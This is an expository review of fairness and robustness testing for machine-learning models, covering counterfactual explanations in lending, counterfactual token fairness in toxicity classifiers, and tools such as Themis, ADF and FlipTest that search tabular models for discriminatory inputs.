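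In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different even when one algorithm finds both, because only adversarial examples must be misclassified. A classifier that is right about every input with a true label has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, such as the 9 that most resembles a particular 3. A smaller difference is that a counterfactual must be the closest input with another decision, whereas an attacker can use any input that is close enough.

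In Freiesleben's loan example, a rejected applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that the bank would have approved the loan if their salary were 5,000 euros higher and they had one fewer outstanding loan. The applicant could also get the loan by claiming to own two more pets. That would be an adversarial example, because pets have no bearing on repayment and the bank is unlikely to check.

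The two papers are compatible, since Pawelczyk and colleagues compare the points that the algorithms return and do not assess whether the new decisions are correct. Sometimes it is impossible to determine this from the features. Dana's nearest counterfactual is an income of 75. Approval may well be right if Dana reaches that income through a raise, but it is a mistake if Dana lies on the form. The model receives the same numbers both times, so no distance calculated from them can distinguish the two cases.

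Freiesleben concludes that measuring robustness with counterfactuals, as CERTIFAI does, "will not work for tabular data scenarios". The objection is sound if robustness means resistance to being fooled. A model that predicts repayment perfectly would still get a low CERScore if most of the lender's applicants were borderline. But the objection is too sweeping if robustness means stability, because a short distance to the counterfactual still means that a small recording error could reverse the decision, whether or not the decision was right. The measure works better for photographs, because a change too faint to see leaves the object as it was, so a new label is nearly always an error.

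### Robust to some changes and responsive to others

Freiesleben suggests defining adversarial examples as small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction. By that standard, a good model's decision would be hard for an applicant to change by getting more pets but easy to change by paying off debt. A model can meet both aims because they concern different features.

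Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar idea in *Counterfactual Training*. During training, their method searches for counterfactuals to some of the training examples. It penalises the model when the finished counterfactuals look unlike real members of the target class, and it uses unfinished ones, from partway through the search, as adversarial examples. Users can also mark features that a person cannot change as "protected" (not in the legal sense), and the model then learns to rely on them less.

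Retraining a model to rely on features that applicants can really change can make recourse easier without weakening the model. Suppose an applicant is 10 points short, and each year of age or 1,000 dollars of debt repaid adds one point. An attacker who can falsify both needs to move a straight-line distance of 10/√2 ≈ 7.1. An honest applicant can change only the debt and needs to move 10. If retraining puts all the weight on debt, at √2 points per 1,000 dollars, and leaves the shortfall at 10, the distance becomes 7.1 for both, which is 29% shorter for the honest applicant and unchanged for the attacker.

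In their experiments, counterfactual training made the changes required by valid counterfactuals 19% smaller on average when some features were protected, and it also improved resistance to attack. It cut implausibility, a measure of how little counterfactuals resemble real data, by up to 90%. So the trade-off that Krishna and colleagues found is not inevitable. But the 19% is an average over datasets, not over groups of people, and a model that relies less on age could still rely on something else that one group finds harder to change.

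Altmeyer and colleagues also describe a method by Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani that deliberately makes a model easy to push towards approval. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, warn that such sensitivity can make advice unreliable. Like Virgolin and Fracaros, they prove that, under mild conditions, a small setback can invalidate the recourse that takes the least effort. Advice that withstands such setbacks can exist only if the model approves at least one person by a margin, so reliable recourse requires some robustness.

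Too much adversarial training may not help, however. Krishna and colleagues found that, on COMPAS, the recourse from Wachter's method became less robust as the adversarial training radius grew. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had more success with a different kind of training, which makes the model behave almost linearly around each person and rely more on features that people can change.

### Which uses of a joint score survive

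The tester can still use one search for both measures if the distances for accepted and rejected people are averaged separately. In the loan example, raising the penalty leaves the average for accepted applicants at 1.25 but increases the average for rejected applicants from 0.75 to 1.25. The whole increase in CERScore therefore comes from rejections that are harder to reverse. If true outcomes are known, the tester can also separate correct decisions from mistakes, since nobody benefits when a wrongful rejection is harder to reverse.

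A single distance works best as a measure of both robustness and bias when a longer distance is better for everyone, as it is for correctly labelled faces. It can work similarly for loans if the search may change only features that should not affect the decision, such as the number of pets. A long distance then means that the model is hard to fool, but does not make it harder for an applicant to reverse a rejection by paying off a debt.

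Adding robustness and fairness together in one score is much harder to defend. CognitiveScale's trust score did this, with a fairness component that depended only on how the burden was divided between groups. In the loan example, group B bears the entire burden both before and after the change, so fairness stays at 0 out of 100. Accuracy doesn't change either, because every decision stays the same. If the robustness component rose with CERScore, the bank could have improved its trust score by increasing the penalty on group B.

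## Toxicity classifiers: swapping the words that name a group

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely readers are to find a comment so rude or disrespectful that they leave the discussion. Websites use the score to decide which comments to hide or send to a moderator. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in a harmless comment should not change the score. If it does, the model is both unstable and biased, so one test can measure both without the conflict that arises for rejected loan applicants. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) treats fairness in text as robustness to such swaps and adapts a fix from research on adversarial examples.

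### Counterfactual token fairness

The test starts from a list of identity terms such as "gay", "straight" and "Muslim". For a comment *x*, let Φ(*x*) be the set of copies in which another term from the list replaces the one in the comment. A classifier *f* satisfies counterfactual token fairness (CTF) with tolerance ε if

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and every } x'\in\Phi(x)$$

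A token is a unit of text, here usually a word. The CTF gap measures how far a model falls short, by averaging the change in score over all the swapped copies:

$$\mathrm{CTF\ gap}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\Phi(x)}\,|f(x)-f(x')|$$

An ordinary classifier that Garg and colleagues trained gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. The same sentence scored 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Christian". If those five words were the whole list, the gap for the "gay" sentence would be its average difference from the other four, (0.96 + 0.52 + 0.70 + 0.94)/4 = 0.78.

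A flip rate would miss some of this, as it did in the loan model. At a threshold of 0.5, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" changes no decision, although the score falls by 0.42. But the gap doesn't show which word scored higher, so a model that scored "straight" at 0.98 and "gay" at 0.02 would have the same gap for that pair.

A model can also fail this test and pass an outcome audit. If two groups are mentioned in different kinds of comments, the model may classify every real comment correctly but misclassify comments in which a swap puts one group's name into the other's usual context.

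### Three repairs

Garg and colleagues trained their classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. They measured fairness on a private set of comments from another forum, where identity terms were more common. They used only comments of at most ten tokens, because swaps are more likely to make sense in short comments. The repairs could use 35 of the 50 identity terms during training. Another 12 were held out to test whether the repairs also worked on terms they hadn't covered, and the remaining three, which were two-word phrases, were used only in evaluation.

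The simplest repair, blindness, replaces every listed term with the same placeholder. Counterfactual augmentation adds swapped copies of comments to the training data, with their original labels. Counterfactual logit pairing changes what the training minimises:

$$\sum_{x}J(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{x}\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\Phi(x)}\,|g(x)-g(x')|$$

*J* is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and *g* is the model's logit. Scores of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so that pair would add 7.8λ to the total.

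The table shows CTF gaps, then the average differences between identity terms in the share of harmless comments the model cleared and in the share of toxic comments it caught.

| Training | CTF gap, harmless comments | Same, held-out terms | CTF gap, toxic comments | Difference in harmless cleared | Difference in toxic caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
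| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Strong logit pairing nearly eliminated the gap for the 35 training terms but cut it by only 16% for the held-out ones, so the choice of training terms largely determines which groups benefit.

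A repair can also be bad even when it reduces the gap to zero. Blindness scored the "gay", "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim" sentences at 0.61 each, so at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged all four, including three that the ordinary model had not flagged. "Christian" was a held-out term and scored 0.16, so the difference between "Muslim" and "Christian" was 0.45, slightly wider than before the repair. Logit pairing did much better, scoring all five sentences at 0.13 or 0.14.

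None of the repairs harmed overall performance. The chance that a model scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one stayed between 96.2% and 96.4%. But on comments with identity terms, the models with smaller CTF gaps cleared more harmless comments and caught fewer toxic ones. Strong logit pairing halved the difference between groups in harmless comments cleared, but made the difference in toxic comments caught more than a third larger. Only weak logit pairing narrowed both differences. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) similarly reports that counterfactual training improved CTF for non-toxic text and worsened it for toxic text.

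### When a swap should change the answer

"That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Training a model to score them equally can harm the group that the insult targets, because the model then has to rate the insult as harmless or the harmless sentence as an insult.

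They handled this by concentrating on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, since most swaps should leave a harmless comment harmless. When a comment is toxic because it uses a stereotype about one group, most swaps will remove the stereotype, so the score should fall. The rule is imperfect because a swap can turn a harmless mention of "black power" into "white power", a white supremacist slogan.

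The ordinary model's CTF gap on toxic comments, 0.241, therefore reflects both bias and correct recognition of insults, which makes it hard to interpret. A comparison with artificial sentences suggests that correct recognition accounts for a substantial part of the gap. In artificial sentences whose toxicity came entirely from words other than the identity term, the gap was smaller for toxic examples (0.061) than for harmless ones (0.180). In real comments, the gap was larger for toxic examples, as expected if their toxicity often depended on the identity term itself.

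Applying logit pairing only to non-toxic comments did not preserve the distinction. The gap on toxic comments still fell to 0.029, because training had given the identity terms nearly the same internal representation, which the model used in all comments.

Garg and colleagues then looked at 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model caught and the strongly paired model missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 had asymmetric counterfactuals, and they attribute a large part of the lost detection to these. Asymmetry does not explain the other 56, which outnumber the 20 toxic comments that only the paired model caught, so most of the lost detection seems to have another cause.

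### Missed attacks

A test limited to harmless comments can show that a model wrongly flags comments that mention a group, but not that it misses abuse aimed at the group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) covered missed abuse with HateCheck, a public test suite in which 421 templates appear in identical form for seven groups. Each template has the same label, hateful or not, for every group, so the benchmark's designers have already decided which swaps are symmetric.

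Wang and Song tested four current language models from Chinese developers. All had a balanced accuracy above 95%. Yet changing only the group named in a template changed the verdict on 10.5% of the 325 hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Most of the difference between groups came from statements about women. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the average for the other six groups on the same templates, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often.

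The models also had to give reasons. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but described the same sentence about women as personal dislike of an individual. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women. (A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict.)

Some of these swaps may be less symmetric than their labels imply. "That woman" ordinarily refers to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so a threat against "that woman" could plausibly be read as personal. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which doesn't target an individual.

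HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic. Adding the definition to the prompt lowered the excess for women to 6.7 points in Hy4 and 2.6 in DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. Wang and Song conclude that the definition does not fix the problem, though the DeepSeek data are also consistent with a drop of 4.1 points, almost the whole gap. The definition omits immigration status, and it clearly increased Hy4's excess for immigrants, from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

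An outcome audit, which compares error rates across groups, would have pointed to a different problem on the same suite. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On identical templates, the excess was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Flagging reclaimed slurs still silences people, but the comparison of error rates mixes that problem with the effect of naming a group.

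### Deletion, substitution and rewriting

References to a group are harder to swap in real comments than in templates, because real comments refer to a group in several ways at once. A comment about Muslim women might also mention headscarves. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of removing such references, then used the results to test the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit.

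The researchers tested four methods of rewriting on 200 non-toxic comments that referred to Islam. Deletion removed the words on a list, and substitution replaced them with Christian equivalents. Polyjuice, a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-2, generated variations. The fourth method gave a much larger language model an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims", collected up to 16 attempts and chose one automatically. Three of the researchers rated the results without knowing which method had produced them. A usable counterfactual had to be fluent, drop every reference to Islam, deserve the same toxicity label as the original and score at least 2 out of 4 for similarity of meaning.

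| Method | Fluent | References removed | Usable | Usable, with meaning 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Substitution | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Large language model | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% | 39.3% |

Word substitution produced by far the largest share of usable results for comments about Islam. For comments about Jewish, transgender or gay people, the two best methods performed about equally, with 35% to 50% of results usable for substitution and 36% to 51% for the large language model, but the researchers tried substitution on only 20 comments per topic. Substitution has trouble when people don't usually name the majority group. If "transgender athletes" becomes "cisgender athletes", the comment is still about transgender issues, because people rarely use the second phrase in other contexts.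 The language model could avoid this problem, for example by changing "born transgender" to "born left-handed".

The choice of method also affected how biased the Perspective API appeared. Its toxicity score fell by an average of 0.08 after substitution, 0.15 after rewriting by the large model and 0.17 after deletion. Each average covers only the comments for which that method gave a usable result, so the three averages come from different sets of comments. The methods also measure different things. Suppose an invented comment scores 0.30 with "Muslim woman", 0.22 with "Christian woman" and 0.13 with "woman". Substitution measures the extra 0.08 for Islam compared with Christianity, while deletion measures the 0.17 for mentioning Islam at all. If a classifier penalised every religion equally, deletion would reveal the bias but substitution would not. Fryer and colleagues suspect that the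 Perspective API penalised religions in a similar way.

### How much depends on the template

Templates avoid the problem of fluency, but their wording can change the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded published templates without changing their meaning, for example from "is a" to "can be described as a". For a toxicity classifier, the rewording reduced the differences between groups in false positives by 25% and increased those in false negatives by 127%. In a test of gender bias in sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 reworded templates led to a different conclusion from the original. Nine no longer showed a significant bias towards men, one showed the reverse bias, and three showed a significant bias where the original had not.

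Recent models still have the problem, though it can take another form. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reworded questions that asked models to rate places. Neither of two closed models was less biased under the original wording, but GPT-6 Luna's refusals on one topic rose from 10% to 61% with the new wording. Poor templates may also hide bias. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test set for Bangladesh, GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English was 0.475 on templates that human reviewers approved and 0.179 on those they rejected, although the two sets also covered different mixes of topics.

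Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*. They inserted words for race into three sets of templates and had language models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Many models wrongly classified sentences with "White" as negative more often than the average for all groups, and wrongly classified them as positive less often. This happened in several model families, with and without fine-tuning.

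Kohankhaki and colleagues explain this by markedness, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. American writers often write "Black president" but rarely "White president", so a template that names every group produces unfamiliar sentences for the default group. The swap then changes how natural the sentence is as well as whom it describes. They leave a proper test of this hypothesis to future work, because it would require training a model from scratch on text that names all groups equally often. An unusual label also does not always raise the score, since Garg's classifier gave "Some people are straight" only 0.02.

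Whether the finding undermines a test depends on the test's purpose. If a moderation system marks down comments that contain the word "White", people who write such comments are affected whatever the cause. But the gap is poor evidence of how the model treats White people in general, because most text about them never states their race. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest also testing the unmarked version, such as "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO", or using real texts for which other records identify the group of the writer or subject.

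### Scores to measure, training to repair

A tester needs only a model's scores (grey-box access) to measure a CTF gap, and can count flips from verdicts alone, as Wang and Song did. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used scores to test five commercial moderation services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. It compared about 35,000 pairs of sentences, which would take at most 19 hours at the Perspective API's limit of one query a second.

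Unlike Garg and colleagues, they kept the sign of each difference, so their results show which group a service penalised. Every service penalised terms for LGBTQIA+ people, and the bias against this group was the strongest overall. The term "gay" scored an average of 0.24 higher than its counterpart. Terms for Latino people usually scored lower than "White", which could be favourable treatment or another effect of markedness.

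The swaps did not explain all of the errors. Google's service wrongly flagged so much harmless text about Muslims that Hartmann and colleagues expected the swaps to show a large gap for that group, but they did not find one. They suggest that the service may have reacted to related words that were not on their list, such as "Islam".

An outsider who finds a gap can do little to close it, because augmentation and logit pairing both require retraining the model. A customer could imitate blindness by masking identity terms before sending a comment, but a model that wasn't trained on the placeholder might score the comment unpredictably. Outsiders also depend on the owner to keep the service running. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will remain active only until December 31, 2026, after which nobody outside Google will be able to rerun the test by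 Fryer and colleagues on it.

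## Searching tabular models for discriminatory inputs, with and without gradients

Fryer and colleagues started from real comments because random strings of words rarely mean anything. Loan applications are easier to invent, because a model can score any combination of valid entries. A program can therefore generate thousands of applicants, change only the race or gender of each, and keep those whose decision changes. Software engineers call such an applicant a discriminatory input and treat it as a bug. Their tools differ mainly in how they choose which applicants to try.

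### Themis: sampling at random

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a black-box testing tool. The user lists the values each feature may take, and Themis creates an applicant by drawing a value for each feature at random. It runs the model on that applicant, then again with each other value of the protected attribute. The causal discrimination score is the share of all possible inputs for which at least one of those swaps changes the decision. Computing this flip rate requires no causal model of the applicants.

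Sampling stops once the margin of error is small enough:

$$\text{margin}=z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}}$$

Here *p* is the share of inputs drawn so far that are discriminatory, *r* is the number drawn, and *z* depends on the confidence level (2.58 for 99%). For a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence, 664 random inputs are enough whatever the true share is.

Themis can also search for every set of features whose score exceeds a threshold. A model with 13 features has 8,191 possible sets, but once one set exceeds the threshold, Themis skips all larger sets that contain it. If changing race alone flips 80% of decisions, then allowing both race and gender to change must flip at least 80%, because every flip from race alone still counts. This pruning cut the number of tests by a factor of 148 on average, but a few very large reductions raise that average. The factors ranged from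 1.2 to 735, with a geometric mean of 26.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 models of income and credit, 12 of them built with methods meant to prevent discrimination. One decision tree was designed to treat men and women equally, and its rates of favourable predictions for the two groups differed by only 0.52 percentage points. Yet changing gender flipped 11.27% of its decisions. The tree favoured men in some circumstances and women in others, so the overall rates were nearly equal. The same tree had a causal discrimination score of 38.40% for race, which its designers had not built it to ignore.

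### ADF: following gradients to the boundary

Developers may want thousands of discriminatory inputs to retrain a model, but random sampling finds them inefficiently when they are rare. A swap changes the decision only if the decision boundary runs between the two copies. Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF) uses white-box access to move pairs of copies towards the boundary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues first published the tool in 2020 and describe it in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021).

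The first phase, global generation, starts from a real record and its swapped copy. If the protected attribute has several values, ADF picks the copy whose output differs most from the original's. It calculates the gradient of the loss for both records. If the two gradients have the same sign for an unprotected feature, it changes that feature by one unit in both records, in the direction that raises the loss. It resets any invalid value to the nearest valid one, checks whether the two records now receive different decisions, and repeats up to ten times. An ordinary adversarial attack uses only one record's gradient and can move both records across the decision boundary together.

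Zhang and colleagues give the example of a man in the Adult census data who works 40 hours a week and whose native country is missing. Changing his gender does not alter the prediction. One search step raises his working week to 41 hours, replaces the code for "missing" with the highest valid country code, and changes several other entries, after which the prediction depends on his gender.

The second phase, local generation, searches for more discriminatory inputs near each one already found. To keep the two copies on opposite sides of the boundary, ADF tends to change features with small gradients, which affect the output least. In the example, it reduces the working week from 41 hours back to 40 and records a second discriminatory input, which describes the same invented man as the first with a working week one hour shorter.

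Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with two black-box tools. Aequitas samples inputs at random until it finds discriminatory ones, then randomly changes them, choosing which features to change with the same probabilities for every input. Symbolic generation approximates the model near an input with a decision tree, reverses one of the tree's conditions at a time, and uses a solver to construct inputs that meet the new conditions. ADF found about 25 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas on average, and 6.5 times as many as symbolic generation in 500 seconds.

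Most of that advantage came from trying more inputs. The share of distinct inputs that were discriminatory was 41% for ADF and 18% for Aequitas, a ratio of only about two. In the timed comparison, the shares were almost equal, at 42.8% for ADF and 41.5% for symbolic generation. ADF's advantage there came from speed, since calculating a gradient takes much less computation than fitting a tree and solving constraints.

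In *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, Du and Chen (2025) gave six tools the same budget of 10,000 distinct inputs. The table shows the percentage of these inputs that were discriminatory by gender on the Adult data. The first three tools are white-box and the other three are black-box. SG stands for symbolic generation.

| Model tested | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | SG | ExpGA | BREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
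| Five-layer network | 27.2 | 30.8 | 32.5 | 22.6 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Six-layer network | 29.1 | 33.3 | 35.1 | 24.1 | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| Logistic regression | 17.5 | 18.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| Random forest | 15.5 | 16.7 | 17.9 | 13.9 | 15.3 | 17.3 |

The white-box tools led by 5 to 7 points on average for the neural networks, but by less than 2 points for the other models. A random forest has no useful gradients, so Du and Chen guided the white-box tools with a measure of each feature's importance instead. ADF was barely ahead of ExpGA on the five-layer network and behind it on logistic regression.

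### A count of bugs is not a rate among people

Zhang and colleagues also sampled inputs at random, as Themis does, to estimate how common discriminatory inputs were. The results differed greatly from those of the search.

| Data and protected attribute | Found by ADF | Share of ADF's inputs | Share of random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, age | 256,980 | 52.3% | 10.88% |
| Census income, race | 139,179 | 40.4% | 9.75% |
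| Census income, gender | 47,644 | 18.4% | 3.14% |
| Bank marketing, age | 364,758 | 52.1% | 4.60% |
| German credit, age | 233,664 | 58.7% | 27.93% |
| German credit, gender | 73,497 | 23.5% | 7.68% |

The bank model has the highest count, but the share of random inputs that are discriminatory is less than half that of the census model for age. A count from a search mostly reflects how long the search ran and how easily it could generate more cases from those it had found. In the loan model, every group B application that scores from 85 up to just under 100 is discriminatory. A search could produce many invented applicants in that range even if no real applicant had ever scored in it.

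The discriminatory inputs are still useful for repairing the models. Zhang and colleagues added 5% of them to the training data and retrained each model, which reduced the share of random inputs that were discriminatory by an average of 57%.

Random inputs also don't reflect how common different kinds of people are. Themis is as likely to generate a 19-year-old widow with a doctorate as a 45-year-old married clerk. To measure how many real applicants a model treats differently, a tester has to swap the attribute in a representative sample of real records. Themis can do this, and Galhotra and colleagues call the result "apparent" discrimination, although it measures the discrimination that applies to a company's customers.

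Zhang and colleagues found that, among 1,000 real Wikipedia comments that mentioned an ethnic group, changing the group changed one toxicity classifier's output for 117. Starting from comments in the same set, ADF generated 261,746 discriminatory texts. An auditor who wants to know how often the classifier is biased needs the rate among the real comments rather than the number of generated texts.

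### When every swap passes

A more serious objection to all these tools is that changing one attribute misses bias that acts through other features. Suppose a bank's model uses only postcode, approving everyone who lives in the north of a city and rejecting everyone in the south. If 80% of group A applicants and 30% of group B applicants live in the north, the bank approves the two groups at those same rates. Postcode acts as a proxy for group, but changing an applicant's group never changes the decision, so Themis gives a causal discrimination score of zero and ADF finds nothing however long it runs.

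Galhotra and colleagues prove that, over the set of all possible inputs, the gap in approval rates between groups can never exceed the causal discrimination score. This example is consistent with their proof. Every combination of group and postcode is equally common in that set, so half of each group lives in the north, and the gap is zero, like the score. The 50-point gap appears only among real applicants, whose group and postcode are correlated.

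Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) point out in *FlipTest* that disparate impact in the United States and indirect discrimination in the United Kingdom do not require the protected attribute to have caused the decision. A model can therefore pass every test that swaps the protected attribute and still discriminate unlawfully.

### FlipTest: comparing people across groups

Black and colleagues compare each member of one group with a similar member of the other. To choose the pairs, they use optimal transport, which finds the one-to-one matching *f* with the smallest average cost:

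$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c\bigl(x_i,f(x_i)\bigr)$$

The cost *c* is the square of the summed absolute differences between two people's features. FlipTest then lists the pairs whose members receive different decisions. The positive flipset contains people the model accepts but whose counterparts it rejects, and the negative flipset contains the reverse.

In the postcode example, the matching with the smallest total distance pairs the 30 northern members of group B with northern members of A, and the 20 southern members of A with southern members of B. The remaining 50 members of B live in the south, and their counterparts in A live in the north. The negative flipset therefore contains these 50 people, who differ from their counterparts in postcode, and the positive flipset is empty. FlipTest needs only the model's decisions and a sample of people from each group.

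Black and colleagues prove that the two flipsets are the same size exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity. This would be true of any one-to-one matching, even a random one, because the difference in size equals the difference between the groups' numbers of approvals. So comparing their sizes adds nothing to an outcome audit. Optimal transport is useful instead for showing who is in the flipsets and how they differ from their counterparts.

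FlipTest can expose bias that an outcome audit misses. In one invented dataset, a hiring model used work experience and hair length, and its designers had constrained it to hire men and women at similar rates. FlipTest still found women in both flipsets. Those the model hired over their male counterparts tended to have much longer hair than those it rejected. The model had met the constraint by favouring long-haired women at the expense of short-haired ones.

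Exact matching is slow for large datasets and varies greatly from sample to sample, so FlipTest approximates it with a neural network trained to turn members of one group into plausible members of the other. The approximation adds noise. When Black and colleagues matched a population to itself, which should produce no flips, each flipset contained about 3% of the data, though they had chosen a very complicated classifier to make the test hard.

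They then tested a deliberately biased model on arrest records from Chicago. It used only age and drug arrests to predict involvement in a shooting, so swapping race would not have changed its predictions. FlipTest matched Black people to white counterparts, and 1,290 of the 3,683 Black people whom the model rated high-risk had low-risk counterparts. Only 4 of the 37,877 rated low-risk had high-risk counterparts. The 1,290 are 3.1% of all the Black people tested, about the size of a flipset in the noise test, so the evidence of bias is the imbalance between 1,290 and 4, which noise would be unlikely to produce.

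When two groups differ greatly, even the best matching has to pair dissimilar people. In another Chicago test, FlipTest paired some older Black people with younger white people, and because the model relied heavily on age, these pairs produced flips in the opposite direction. Black and colleagues treat a flipset as a reason to investigate further, since a difference in experience or age may justify a different decision.

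### Changing the dependent features too

The other reply is to keep the individual and change whatever depends on the protected attribute. *FairLay-ML* (2024) shows why even a simple swap can need this, with the example of changing a record's sex from male to female but leaving the relationship as "Husband". If the model's prediction changes, it may be a false alarm, and if it stays the same, the test may have missed bias that changing "Husband" to "Wife" might have revealed. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which describes another gradient-based tool, acknowledges that unrealistic copies can make the tool overstate discrimination.

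Causal models, as Kusner and colleagues use them, specify what else to change, but the answer depends heavily on the model. Suppose each applicant in the postcode example has a background factor *u*, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that members of A live in the north if *u* is below 80, and members of B if *u* is below 30. A rejected member of B then has a *u* between 30 and 100, and would have lived in the north as a member of A if *u* was below 80. The chance of that is 50/70, or 71%.

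Other assumptions fit the same data. If where someone would live as a member of A is unrelated to where they live as a member of B, the chance is 80%. If group has no effect on address, and they are correlated only because the bank advertised to the two groups in different areas, the chance is zero.

An algorithm can infer a causal model from data, but it can get the direction of some effects wrong. Du and Chen used one called LiNGAM to decide which features their search should vary alongside the protected attribute. This raised the share of discriminatory inputs or the measured gap between groups in 93% of their comparisons. But on the Adult data, LiNGAM produced a graph where age influences gender through marital status, which is impossible. Such errors would matter a great deal for estimating what a person's record would have looked like in another group. They matter little for guiding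 a search, because Du and Chen still count an input as discriminatory only if changing the protected attribute alone flips the decision.

*TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) changes a protected attribute without using a causal graph. It first measures how much information the attribute carries about the other features. If there is little, it changes only the attribute. Otherwise, it trains one network to compress each record and a second to predict the attribute from the compressed version, until the second can no longer do so. It then rebuilds the record with the new attribute. TabChange outperformed the other methods in 8 of 11 tests that changed one attribute, measured by how often the new records were both realistic and close to the originals. But it learns only which features go together, so when it changes an applicant's group, it might also move the applicant to the north, whether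 group membership affected the address or the bank's advertising created the link.

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, tried using a language model's general knowledge instead. They tested TabPFN, a neural network for tables, on predicting urinary tract infections in young children from the UTICalc dataset and reoffending from the COMPAS records. For each person, they made one copy with only race changed, and asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to make another by changing race and any features that plausibly depend on it. The score is the average size of the change in predicted probability, calculated like the CTF gap for toxicity classifiers.

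The language model often generated counterfactuals that were inconsistent with the rules LiNGAM inferred from the data. The researchers discarded these, which made up 31.9% of the counterfactuals for UTICalc and 22.8% of those for COMPAS. Some of the discarded counterfactuals may have been correct, since LiNGAM can make errors.

They then tried to reduce the score by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations. They calculated the vector from the difference between the network's activations on the original records and on the counterfactuals. The table shows how the score and accuracy changed.

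| Counterfactuals used for the vector | Score on UTICalc | Accuracy on UTICalc | Score on COMPAS | Accuracy on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flips, UTICalc | −0.154 | −5.5 points | −0.089 | −4.3 points |
| Plain flips, COMPAS | −0.125 | −1.0 point | +0.165 | −2.5 points |
| Language model, UTICalc | −0.021 | No change | −0.018 | −2.0 points |
| Language model, COMPAS | −0.088 | No change | −0.046 | −0.6 points |

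Vectors from plain flips usually reduced the score more, but one of them made it much worse on COMPAS. Anderson and colleagues suspect that plain flips create unrealistic records, so that part of the vector represents how unrealistic the records are instead of race. The comparison can't confirm or rule this out, because the two methods also used different numbers of records and only the language model's counterfactuals were filtered. Scoring the same people with both kinds of counterfactual would show more directly how much of race's effect on the prediction comes through other features.

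### Does causal fairness reduce to equal approval rates?

If causal counterfactuals depend so much on assumptions, an auditor might prefer to compare approval rates. Rosenblatt and Teal Witter argue that little would be lost, because counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent. They also compared three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness with simple benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks were fairer, more accurate and faster than all three algorithms across several datasets. Unlike the existing algorithms, both preserve the order of individuals within each group.

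Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that demographic parity concerns a population, while counterfactual fairness concerns an individual. Silva argues that an adversary can take any model that satisfies demographic parity and choose a causal explanation that fits the data but under which the model is counterfactually unfair.

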